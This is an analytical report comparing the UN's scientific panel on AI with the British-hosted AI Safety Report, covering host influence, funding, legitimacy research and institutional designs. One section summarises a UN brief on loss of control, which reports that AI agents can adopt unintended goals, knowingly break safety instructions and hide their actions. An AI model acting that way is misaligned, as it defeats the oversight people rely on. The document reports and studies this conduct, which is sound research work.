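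The UN Panel therefore has an institutional host, and a few passages in its report suit that host. The members start from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggest that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. The members may sincerely hold these views, since people who apply to join a UN panel probably think well of the UN. But if the AI Safety Report contained equally favourable remarks about Britain, readers would suspect that the secretariat had influenced the text.

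### Three governments and a private fund

The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", which in practice meant looking for donors. The secretariat thanks four of them in the July report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation set up by the founder of eBay. The secretariat says the Panel could not have done its work without them.

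The report names the four donors but does not give the amounts, separate money from help in kind, or mention any conditions. If one donor gave nine-tenths of the money, the Panel would depend on it far more than if all four gave equal shares. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that request. Similarly little is public about the cost of the AI Safety Report.

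Spain comes closest to being a national sponsor. It led the negotiations on the resolution together with Costa Rica, offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting and is one of the donors. Still, only one of the Panel's 40 members is Spanish, and none of the report's main topics is of special interest to Spain.

The Panel's links with industry have attracted more attention than its links with donor governments. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Members must disclose their interests, but the July report omits their declarations, so readers cannot judge from it how serious any conflict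 is. A panel without a national host can still have members or funders with a stake in its subject.

### What the two bodies cover

The main text of the July report runs to 36 pages. It opens with general findings and then goes through seven domains, with two to four pages on each:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
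- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability.

The table compares this coverage with the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report, from which Bengio had dropped six topics.

| Topic | AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 pages | One point in the finding on AI agents, and mentions elsewhere |
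| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | A case study and several points |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 pages | Mainly as a gap in the evidence; military uses excluded |
| Labour market | 5 pages | Part of the economic domain |
| Human autonomy | 7 pages | Part of one domain |
| Bias | Dropped | Part of the finding on human rights |
| Global AI divide | Dropped | Two of the eight general findings |
| Market concentration | Dropped | One of the eight general findings |
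| Environment | Dropped | One point and a gap in the evidence |
| Privacy | Dropped | Part of the finding on human rights |
| Copyright | Dropped | Passing mentions |
| Uses in health, education and farming | No section | One domain |

The UN Panel covers far more subjects than the AI Safety Report, in far less depth. This difference follows fairly directly from their mandates, because the General Assembly asked the Panel to cover opportunities and impacts as well as risks. It is weak evidence about British influence, since the first two editions of the AI Safety Report were also broad.

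The two reports are more alike in their approach. Both are mainly about general-purpose AI and use the idea of an "evidence dilemma", which the UN Panel took from the AI Safety Report. Both single out AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. When Bengio presented the AI Safety Report in New Delhi in February, he said a key emerging risk was the rise of agents that can work for long periods and use the internet, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Five months later the UN Panel called agents a "governance step change".

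### The brief on loss of control

In July the members gave examples of subjects for future thematic briefs: the environment, child safety, how well governance works, and uses of AI in fields such as law and finance. Loss of control was not among them, though the members said they would respond to pressing issues as they arose. In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, they made loss of control the subject of their first brief.

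The Panel published the brief on 21 September as an advance unedited version, while world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, can pursue it, and works in an environment that lets it do so. All three had now occurred in a real system. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The members were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control.

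The change of plan may reflect Bengio's existing concerns, the seriousness of the incident, or both. According to Oweke, thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That makes them an easier way for a few determined members to raise a subject quickly.

### A complaint about priorities

A week after the July report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first without explaining why, and had covered the harms of existing AI systems and the inequalities behind them in much less depth. They wrote that this emphasis matched the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they did not question. They objected that without a published method for choosing and ranking topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis was a considered judgement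 or an accident of who was on the Panel.

Dignum disclosed that in 2023 and 2024 she belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. She is therefore unlikely to oppose the idea of a UN panel, but she may have had firm expectations of what it should become.

The complaint about method is well founded. In their summary, the members say they did not try to cover every opportunity and risk but chose "some of the most pressing ones". They do not explain how they decided which were pressing.

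The claim about thin treatment is harder to support. Of the eight general findings, the two most concerned with testing and controlling advanced systems fill roughly three pages, while those on concentrated power, the AI divide, disinformation and human rights fill about seven. Tucker and colleagues have a better case if they mean prominence rather than length, because the first finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and the UN's web page for the report presents a similar point as its "central warning".

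Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments filter what the Panel publishes and whether it sets its own agenda. The Panel's published statements partly answer these questions. The members write that they had full discretion over the content, and that the report represents a "broad consensus" which does not commit any member to every point. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the findings. These assurances concern outside interference and do not explain how 40 people with different specialities agreed on an order of priority, or what the minority thought.

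After the September brief, three of the critics returned to the subject in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They asked why the Panel had chosen this incident over others, and argued that it had drawn attention away from the company's liability by treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle about AI models. The Panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and it pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, but it ranked the models' behaviour as the graver concern. A panel led by specialists in company law might have accepted the same facts and reversed that order.

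### One scientist under two hosts

The UN Panel gave advanced AI a prominent place without a British secretariat, so that emphasis evidently does not require a British host. The most likely other explanations for it are the people involved and the state of the research.

The members' interests seem to have shaped the UN report. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, is known for her work on disinformation, and one of the eight general findings is that AI can erode people's "shared reality". Sonia Livingstone, the British member, studies children's rights online, and the report gives these rights particular attention. A full-page explanation of why language models write fluent falsehoods comes from an article that another member, Bernhard Schölkopf, co-wrote. Bengio's concern with advanced AI fits the same pattern. However, the UN chose these people because they were experts on important subjects,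 so a panel without them might well have covered those subjects too.

The research itself could also explain the emphasis on agents. By 2026 agents were improving quickly and companies were using them, so almost any group of experts would have discussed them.

The two reports are also not independent of each other. The UN Panel cites the 2026 AI Safety Report seven times, including for its argument that the public has to rely on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe. If British staff had nudged the AI Safety Report towards certain risks, the UN Panel could have picked up that emphasis from it. The reports would then be similar partly because of the British host, even though no British official worked on the UN text.

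Two bodies are too few to separate these explanations, but comparing them does make it less plausible that the AI Safety Report emphasises frontier risks only because Britain houses its staff. The comparison provides much less evidence about smaller effects, such as whether British priorities influenced the decision to drop bias.

The Panel's next annual report, for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, could provide better evidence because the members will have had much longer to write it. If they borrowed from Bengio's earlier work mainly because they were short of time, the new report should resemble the AI Safety Report less.

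The other opportunity is the General Assembly's review of the Panel during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The current members serve until February 2029. If governments moved the secretariat out of ODET at that review without changing the membership or mandate, the same experts would do the same job under a new host.

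## Whether a national host lowers trust in the findings

Even if British staff never changed a word of the AI Safety Report, an official in Brasília might trust it less because a British institute ran the process. The report would then lose some *perceived legitimacy*, the belief that a body has a right to be heeded because its process is fair. Political scientists have run many experiments on this belief, but most concern the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Court rather than scientific assessments.

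### The nationality of the person in charge

*China's Leadership of IOs* (Arias and Hulvey, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of a host. It surveyed 533 people in Brazil and 537 in France. Each read a short article about the election of a UN leader, who was randomly described as Swiss, Chinese or American. Compared with a Swiss leader, a Chinese leader lowered the UN's perceived legitimacy by about nine percentage points and an American leader lowered it by about five. The effect of a Chinese leader appeared in both countries, but the effect of an American leader was not statistically significant among Brazilians alone.

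Arias and Hulvey also checked whether such leaders change what their organisations do. They examined 12,481 projects by 11 UN agencies between 1988 and 2022, and found that electing a Chinese head had little effect on which countries benefited. The public therefore rated the UN lower because of an influence that the researchers could barely detect. Similarly, a national host could lower trust in the body it hosts even if it behaved impeccably.

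The country in charge may even gain trust while the organisation loses it. French respondents who read about a Chinese leader trusted China about six points more. If hosting works the same way, Britain could gain trust by running the AI Safety Report while the report itself lost some.

Not every foreign nationality has this effect. Han and Li (2024), in *Erosion of International Organizations’ Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, asked 1,451 Americans to imagine that the World Court had split evenly in a case against the United States and that the court's president had broken the tie against their country. When the president was Chinese, the court's perceived legitimacy fell by 7.4 points. Presidents from Britain, Russia, Japan, Jamaica and Uganda made no detectable difference, though only a small part of the sample was shown each one. Han and Li got the same result in the United States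 nine months later. In Britain, where people also had a poor opinion of China, a Chinese president made no difference. Han and Li conclude that Americans were reacting to a rival superpower, not to foreigners in general.

Britain may lower trust in the AI Safety Report less than a Chinese or American host would, because it is not a superpower. But Americans' indifference to a British judge doesn't show how Indians or Nigerians would react to a British secretariat.

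Both experiments probably exaggerate how much the public would care in ordinary life. Arias and Hulvey printed the key information in bold, underlined italics and asked people to summarise the article. Few members of the public know who employs the staff of a scientific assessment, though officials who handle the report are much more likely to know.

### How nationality compares with procedure

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) tested a wider range of qualities on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some people read a favourable statement about an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while others read no statement. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. All six qualities raised confidence,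 by 0.256 to 0.528 points.

Officials and other influential people respond to procedure too. In *Good Governance and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Custer, Heinzel and colleagues asked 2,083 of them in 148 mostly low- and middle-income countries and territories to rate invented aid organisations from 1 to 5. Government employees were the largest group.

The table converts the results to a 100-point scale for rough comparison. The studies differ in their questions, organisations and samples.

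| What the researchers varied | Effect on confidence or legitimacy | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese leader instead of Swiss | −9 | Arias and Hulvey |
| American leader instead of Swiss | −5 | Arias and Hulvey |
| Chinese judge decides against the respondent's country (US) | −7 | Han and Li |
| Countries have an equal say | +3 | Dellmuth and colleagues |
| Decisions are efficient | +5 | Dellmuth and colleagues |
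| Many staff from the respondent's country instead of few | +4 | Custer and colleagues |
| Equal vote on the governing body instead of no seat | +6 or 7 | Custer and colleagues |
| Consultation with affected people or civil society | +10 | Custer and colleagues |

Having a compatriot as head of the organisation did not raise confidence among the officials and other elites. This doesn't contradict Arias and Hulvey, because Custer and colleagues did not test a head from a rival power. The result suggests that a government's trust in an assessment would rise little if one of its nationals were chair, and more if its nationals were among the staff.

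Several other studies suggest that people dislike bodies that one country dominates. McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*, argue that people in developing countries are more willing to engage with bodies that give those countries more voice. Citizens of the dominant country may object too. In *At What Cost?*, an experiment on the costs and influence of the largest donor, American liberals disliked American dominance because it seemed unfair.

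The main contrary evidence is observational. Tallberg and Verhaegen's *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers* surveyed political and social elites in six countries about eight institutions. It found only limited support for a link between a country's voice in an institution and how legitimate its elites consider that institution. This may fit with the experiments if people care about control when someone draws their attention to it, but usually judge an institution on other things.

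### Unwelcome findings and prior beliefs

Readers have little reason to ask who produced a report if they like its conclusions. For this reason, Han and Li chose a court case that the United States lost, since winners seldom question a court. In an American experiment on a UN panel, Chow and Han (2022) found that greater racial and gender diversity made the panel seem fairer and made people more willing to accept a report whose conclusions they disliked.

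If AI assessments work the same way, a British host would lower trust most where the findings are least welcome. For example, a warning about AI models that anyone can download would be less welcome in a country whose companies release such models than in one without such companies.

Climate change may be an exception. None of the six qualities that Dellmuth and colleagues tested had a statistically significant effect on confidence in the UN's climate work, although five did for the IMF. *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* suggests that people's existing beliefs about climate change probably determine their confidence. Earlier work by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, as summarised by Dellmuth and colleagues, found that the public sees global environmental governance as more legitimate when civil society is involved. It is unclear which pattern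 AI will follow. If people already have firm views on whether AI is dangerous, changing the host of an assessment may hardly affect whether they believe it.

Much of the public will form an opinion of a hosted report from what others say about it. *Legitimacy Politics* (2023) describes experiments in Germany, Britain and the United States which found that governments and non-governmental organisations influence people's view of an international body more than the body itself does. Ghassim's *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* reports a worldwide experiment which found that attacks by governments have a limited effect, and that an organisation can generally neutralise them by defending itself. A minister who dismissed the AI Safety Report as British propaganda might therefore do some damage, but a prompt answer could repair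 much of it.

### How distrust of early climate assessments grew

Frank Biermann's research on India shows that an assessment's intended audience can come to distrust it. Few scientists from developing countries worked on the early climate assessments, and many Indian experts saw the results as rich countries' science.

One quarrel was over a 1990 ranking of greenhouse gas emitters, in which the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, placed India, China and Brazil near the top. The institute had divided the capacity of oceans and forests to absorb these gases among countries in proportion to their emissions, so the largest emitters received the largest allowances. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, divided it by population instead, which removed most of India's apparent excess.

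The Indian critics objected not only because the work came from a foreign institution, but also because they had found a judgement about fairness in what looked like a technical calculation. More Indian participants might have spotted it before publication. Distrust of a host can therefore be a reasonable response to choices that the host's own experts did not notice they were making.

The IPCC has had many hosts, but its authors have still come disproportionately from Europe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), 42 per cent of authors on several recent IPCC reports came from Europe, while Africa, Asia and Latin America together supplied less than a third. The current round will draw on more than 660 scientists from 90 countries, with record participation from the global south, according to Eco-Business' *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*.

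Adding authors helps only up to a point. *Participant Diversity* describes barriers for scientists who are from the global south or are not native English speakers. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hughes's advice for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, adds that international journals contain less research on developing countries' concerns. Even a perfectly balanced team would still have to review that literature, whichever country paid for its staff.

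### What governments have done with the two AI reports

If British hosting discouraged governments from backing the AI Safety Report, some of those that stayed away should have supported the UN Panel. The clearest refusals do not fit that pattern. The United States, for example, declined to back the report's 2026 edition and also voted against appointing the UN Panel's members.

China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated advisers to the British-hosted report, and an Indian minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. China also engaged with the UN Panel. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the Panel's preliminary findings without criticism and quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying that the science was "drawn from every region". Xinhua's report was based on a press release, though, so it is not an endorsement by the Chinese government.

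Taking part is weak evidence that a government trusts the findings, because nominating an expert takes little effort and a government may do so to monitor a process it distrusts. Presenting the report to its own citizens is a slightly stronger sign. Australia's industry department has a web page that summarises the findings of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues and describes the writers as independent experts. The page also names the Australian member of the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and four Australian organisations that contributed, but it does not mention the British secretariat. The department evidently thought its readers would be more interested in Australian involvement than in the host.

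A law, budget or safety standard that relied on the report would be much better evidence than a web page. Researchers could count such uses by country and compare governments that had a nominee on the advisory panel with those that did not. They would have to account for prior interest in AI risk, which makes a government more likely both to nominate someone and to cite the report.

Taking part in a report can lead governments to trust it more. Hughes explains that when governments comment on IPCC drafts, their officials learn the science, agree on a position across departments and begin to feel "ownership" of the result. The British-hosted report has an advantage here because the nominees of 29 governments can comment on its drafts, whereas governments have no formal part in reviewing the UN Panel's text. But more than 160 other UN members have no nominee on the British-hosted report, though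 they did have a vote on who joined the UN Panel.

### Whether a capable host can earn trust

Supporters of a national host can argue that readers care more about getting a good report quickly than about who employs the staff. The experiments lend this some support. In the study by Dellmuth and colleagues, efficient decision-making raised confidence by 0.460, effective problem-solving by 0.368, and giving countries an equal say by 0.256. NASA's ozone assessment also won acceptance abroad under American leadership.

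Britain delivered the interim edition six months after the Bletchley summit, more than two years before the UN Panel published anything. The Panel has a very different host, but its experts later cited the 2026 edition, so they evidently found it useful.

Publishing quickly is less of an advantage now that the UN Panel also publishes reports, and outsiders find quality hard to judge. A ministry with its own AI specialists can check whether the report describes the research accurately, but one without them has to rely on signs such as who wrote it and who paid for it. The governments that most need an international assessment may therefore be the ones most affected by which country hosts it.

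### An experiment on the host itself

None of these experiments varied which country housed or paid for a scientific assessment. Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment, giving everyone the same one-page summary of findings about AI and telling them at random that the staff worked for a British government institute, a Chinese one, a Swiss one or the UN. Because the text would be identical, any difference in belief would come from the host's name. A fifth group would read the summary with no host named, to show how people react when nobody draws their attention to it.

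Half of each group should read a finding that is unwelcome in their country, and the other half a welcome one. The researchers should ask both whether people trust the body and whether they believe the finding, because someone who trusts the UN more than Britain might still believe the same finding from either. For the same reason, a general survey of whom people trust on AI could not replace this test.

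The experiment would need about 390 people per group, or nearly 2,000 for all five groups in each country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two hosts on a 100-point scale. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,090 people per group. Both estimates assume that answers typically differ from the average by about 25 points (the standard deviation).

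Officials matter more than the public here, but they are harder to recruit. Only 4.3 per cent of the people who received an invitation from Custer and colleagues completed their experiment. At that rate, 2,000 answers would take more than 46,000 invitations. Researchers could recruit fewer officials by testing only the British and UN labels, or by asking each official to judge several summaries with different hosts.

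## Designs that limit a host's influence, and what they cost

Governments can limit a host's influence by moving an assessment's staff elsewhere or by changing the rules its staff and authors work under. Any new home has owners, funders and employees with their own interests, so a move may only replace one kind of influence with another. New rules usually cost less, and Britain could adopt several of them while keeping the secretariat of the AI Safety Report.

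### Rating the candidates

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues rated three possible successors to Britain as host on four criteria. Competence covers money, connections, expertise and experience. Independence means that no government, company or school of thought captures the work. Robustness is the ability to keep going through disputes that involve the host's own members or funders. Global inclusiveness means attracting a wide range of countries, including at least those that build the most advanced AI.

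| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues offered these ratings as a starting point for closer analysis, and events since August 2024 have changed the case for each candidate.

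### One national institute, or two

Leaving the report at the UK AI Security Institute would keep its staff close to people who test advanced models and deal regularly with the companies that build them. It would also let one government halt most of the work.

Sharing the secretariat between two countries would reduce that risk. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, already works this way. *Annual Report 2025* (McGrath, Kosti and Koelbl, 2026) lists two hosts for the partnership, the World Academy of Sciences in Trieste and the US National Academy of Sciences in Washington. The AI Safety Report partly shares its secretariat this way, because some of the staff work at Mila in Montréal.

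How much a second site limits the first depends on the work each does. If staff in London drafted the outline and suggested authors while staff in Montréal checked references, Britain would keep most of its opportunities to shape the agenda. Each site would also need its own funding, or the government that paid for both could close both. A partner with different priorities, such as Brazil or India, would be more likely than Canada, a close ally of Britain, to notice a missing topic, though the two sites would probably take longer to agree.

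### The network of AI institutes

Government AI institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's mission statement (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. A year later the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Giving the report to the network would therefore leave Britain in a leading role, but it would have to answer to nine other members.

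Those members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain but not China. Since 29 countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report, moving the report to the network could make it less inclusive.

The network also has a different task, which is to agree on how to test models rather than to review the research on jobs or human autonomy. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, its members marked the completion of their first guidance document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and keeping records.

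Pouget and colleagues rated the network strong on robustness because it had few members and kept to technical subjects. So far they have been right, since AISI still lists the United States as a member even though it declined to back the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report. That may be because shared testing methods commit a government to very little. If so, taking on a report about risks would make the network less robust.

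### The OECD, the International Science Council and the UN

The OECD publishes technical reports such as its *Economic Outlook* every year, so it could probably deliver an AI assessment on time. Its main weakness is that its 38 members are mostly wealthy countries. Its merger with the Global Partnership on AI gave some non-members, such as India, a place in its AI work, but China belongs to neither body. If the consensus rule for its shared AI reports also applied to an assessment of frontier AI, the United States could block a report that it now declines to endorse.

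The International Science Council has no governments to satisfy, but it would have to raise money for the project and build its expertise in AI. Pouget and colleagues suggest combining government and charitable funds to avoid depending on one donor. They point to the council's committee on Antarctic research, in which delegates from 46 countries set the direction and scientists do the work. That committee's findings have been robust, but governments have been slow to act on them, and talks on protected areas in the Southern Ocean have dragged on since 2002. The council looks more attractive now that the UN Panel gives governments their own forum, because independence matters more than political standing for a second report. But the council and the panel might compete for the same donors.

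A scientific conference could also take on part of the task. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organise its participants to work out what they agree on. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, far more than any expert panel could hold. Bommasani would have the AI Safety Report continue to review evidence. Using the conference would avoid a national host, but NeurIPS relies heavily on money from AI companies, the industry under assessment.

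Pouget and colleagues advised against giving the frontier report to the UN. They doubted the technical depth of UN staff and expected other AI work to stretch those staff thin. But they thought a UN-led report was probably the most viable option if governments could support only one scientific report.

### A jointly funded institute in a neutral country

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) grew out of an American and Soviet initiative. It opened in 1972 in Laxenburg, near Vienna, so that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could work together on subjects such as energy and the environment. Scientific organisations govern it, but governments supply much of its money. It does original research as well as advising governments, so it is only a rough model for an AI assessment.

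Austria's influence seems to have been modest. The country supplied many of the institute's staff, 178 people between 2021 and 2025, according to IIASA's *Austria* page. Researchers from Austria contributed to 768 publications in those years, but only 70 of the institute's publications were about Austria. IIASA's 470 staff in 2025 came from 61 countries, according to its *Gender Equality Report 2025* (2026).

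IIASA's trouble came from a funder, the United States. It and the Soviet Union each paid $2.3 million a year until the Reagan administration cancelled the American share, according to a newspaper column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. She also wrote that Reagan persuaded Margaret Thatcher to end British participation. Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, could not prevent the American withdrawal. The National Security Council's *Reply to Chancellor Kreisky on U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1982) records that Reagan signed a letter to him reaffirming the decision.

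IIASA survived, with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences taking over the American membership and raising private money for it until the US government resumed full funding in 1992. But the government had asked for changes before resuming funding. In December 1989 the president decided that IIASA should redirect its research towards issues of concern to the United States, especially global environmental change. An American committee then helped write a ten-year plan, which IIASA's council adopted in June 1991, according to a grant summary on the website Grantome.

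The order of events suggests that the prospect of American money helped shift the agenda, although the United States neither hosted the institute nor, at the time, paid for its own membership. This evidence is limited because global environmental change was becoming a priority in many countries, and because the summary supported a grant to the same committee, which had reason to stress its own importance. Still, the US National Academies describe one of the committee's tasks as ensuring that IIASA's research agenda reflects American interests.

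IIASA now has more sources of income. In May 2025 it had 18 national members and one regional member, together representing 36 countries (IIASA, 2026). Research funders in member countries supplied just over half of its €22.7 million budget in 2018, and the rest came from contracts, grants and donations, according to IIASA's *Financials* page. A neutral location helped the superpowers cooperate, but having many funders probably does more to protect the agenda.

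An AI institute on this model would take a long time to set up. A White House memorandum of April 1966 laid out the policy that led to IIASA, six years before the institute opened. The AI Safety Report, by contrast, went from a summit agreement to an interim edition in six months.

### Why Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports

Choosing one home assumes there should be one report. Pouget and colleagues wanted two, partly because governments differ over how much a report should cover. They also thought that wide coverage slows the work and gives participants more to disagree about, and that relying on peer-reviewed research protects rigour but leaves out much of what companies know. In their view, involving officials in the drafting helps governments accept the findings but can weaken those findings, especially where experts have to judge how likely something is.

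In their plan, the UN would publish a broad report every few years, with close government involvement, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the annual report on advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions it covers but would not edit the findings. The two bodies could exchange observers, share advisers and sign an agreement for the UN to use the annual report, but neither would have to wait for the other.

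The General Assembly instead chose independent experts whose annual report needs no government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the acceptance that comes from involving governments. The UN Panel's first report covered loss of control only briefly, though the members returned to the subject in September 2026.

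The AI Safety Report and the UN Panel are therefore more alike than Pouget and colleagues intended. Having both still limits any host's influence, because readers can compare them and experts who fail to get a topic into one can try the other. But this check is weaker while Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both and the UN Panel cites the AI Safety Report.

Another drawback, according to Bommasani, is that parallel attempts to form a scientific consensus can fragment it. This is a problem for findings of fact, since governments could choose whichever version suited them. It may be an advantage for priorities, because two reports with different outlines make it obvious that somebody chose each outline.

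### The 2010 review of the IPCC

The most thorough outside study of an assessment's rules is the review of the IPCC's procedures by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair requested it in March 2010, after a scandal over errors in the IPCC's 2007 report, including a badly wrong claim about how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt. Twelve experts consulted more than 400 people and finished in about four months. The UN Environment Programme commissioned the work for $950,000, and seven governments and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) contributed money.

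The resulting report, the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), found that the co-chair whose country houses and pays for a working group's support unit generally has "a particularly strong voice" in the group. A unit needs the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff, so only countries willing to pay for one could put forward a developed-country co-chair. The reviewers suggested that foundations or companies could help developing countries set up units, provided they attached no conditions.

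The review also illustrates how staff may influence a report. Its experts came from about ten countries, but four of its seven staff worked for the US National Research Council and two for Britain's Royal Society. When the reviewers recommended new rules on conflicts of interest and on handling comments, they used the National Research Council's rules as a model. Staff from elsewhere might have suggested other models, though the council's rules may well have been the best available, since it conducts hundreds of assessments a year.

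The IPCC adopted many of the review's recommendations and completed the reforms in June 2012, nearly two years after the review came out (IPCC, 2012). It created an executive committee, limited its leaders to one term in each post and wrote a policy on conflicts of interest. It declined to elect the head of its secretariat and kept the post an appointed one, according to its own summary of the reforms.

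### Publishing the outline and opening up the choice of authors

A host has its best chance to shape an agenda before anyone outside sees an outline. Publishing the draft outline, with reasons for including or rejecting each topic, would let outsiders object in time. The IPCC already sends its outlines to governments. The InterAcademy Council wanted the IPCC to explain how it chose the people who drafted them, and Tucker and colleagues asked the UN Panel to publish its method for selecting priorities. If the planners of the 2026 AI Safety Report had published a draft outline with reasons, they would have had to defend dropping bias and the global AI divide while there was still time to restore them.

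Publishing an outline takes weeks and invites lobbying. It may also make the outline harder to change. The InterAcademy Council found that the IPCC fixed its outlines so early that authors struggled to include new science. AI research moves faster than climate research, so the authors would need permission to add a subject later, with a published reason. Otherwise the report might not cover a serious mid-year incident until the next edition.

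Open nomination weakens a host's influence over who writes the report, because the staff no longer depend on people they already know. Some influence remains because someone still has to sort the applications. Governments nominate many IPCC authors, and scientists from developing countries told the InterAcademy Council that officials did not always nominate the best people. The council recommended publishing the criteria for choosing authors and consulting more widely with academies and universities.

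*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, suggested an open call for the UN Panel's main experts that would exclude anyone who worked in industry or government or had other significant ties to either. Each working group could have included up to three people with industry ties, for their knowledge of the latest systems. The UN adopted the open call but not the exclusion, so employees of technology companies could join the Panel.

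The UN's process took more than four months from the call for applications to the appointments. The organisers of an annual report could not wait that long every year, so they would have to appoint people for several years, as the UN does.

### Pooling the money and limiting each funder's share

Tucker and colleagues recommend a pooled fund for the UN Panel so that no government can earmark its support for a particular output. Funding commitments that last several years also protect against influence, because staff who know their jobs are safe until 2030 have less reason to worry about a minister's reaction to this year's draft. The InterAcademy Council raised money from several sponsors for each project, while the Dutch academy that housed its office paid the overheads.

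Pooled funding requires staff to find and reassure many donors instead of one, and parliaments may be unwilling to promise money beyond the next budget. A donor who supplies most of the pool can still threaten to leave, which a cap on each funder's share is meant to prevent.

Suppose an assessment costs 3 million a year and one government pays 90 per cent. If that government leaves, 0.3 million remains, and most of the staff lose their jobs. If each funder's share is capped at 20 per cent, or 0.6 million, at least 2.4 million remains after one funder leaves and at least 1.8 million after two leave.

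The cap is useful only if other funders contribute. Together they must supply at least 80 per cent of the budget, so the budget cannot exceed the total they offer divided by 0.8. The table assumes that four other funders share the cost equally and that the original government pays as much as the cap allows.

| Total offered by the four other funders | Largest possible budget with a 20% cap |
|---|---|
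| 0.3 million | 0.375 million |
| 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2.4 million | 3 million |

In the first row, the cap reduces a budget of 3 million to 375,000, which might pay for a few people. The assessment would be independent but could hardly function. Governments could avoid this by lowering the cap in stages as new donors join. An assessment with only one willing donor could at least build up a reserve of three months' spending, or 0.75 million here. That would give the staff time to finish a draft and look for money, but it would not reduce the donor's influence in the meantime.

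Equal payments from two rivals, as at IIASA in its early years and at the Health Effects Institute, also cap each side's share, but they balanced the two sides' influence because the funders distrusted each other. Five close allies paying 20 per cent each would meet a cap without adding a new point of view.

### Declaring interests and separating staff from policy

Scientific bodies commonly require declarations of interest, but their rules vary, as Tucker and colleagues show by comparing three of them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a committee review them. For the UN Panel, Tucker and colleagues prefer publication, along with rules for *recusal*, where people stand aside from decisions in which they have a stake.

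The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its authors, leaders or support-unit staff before the 2010 review. It adopted one in May 2011 (IPCC, 2011) and agreed the procedures that November. The IPCC's elected leaders got 13 of the 15 seats on the committee that applies the policy, and people with legal expertise got the other two (IPCC, 2016). A committee of outsiders might judge IPCC leaders more strictly.

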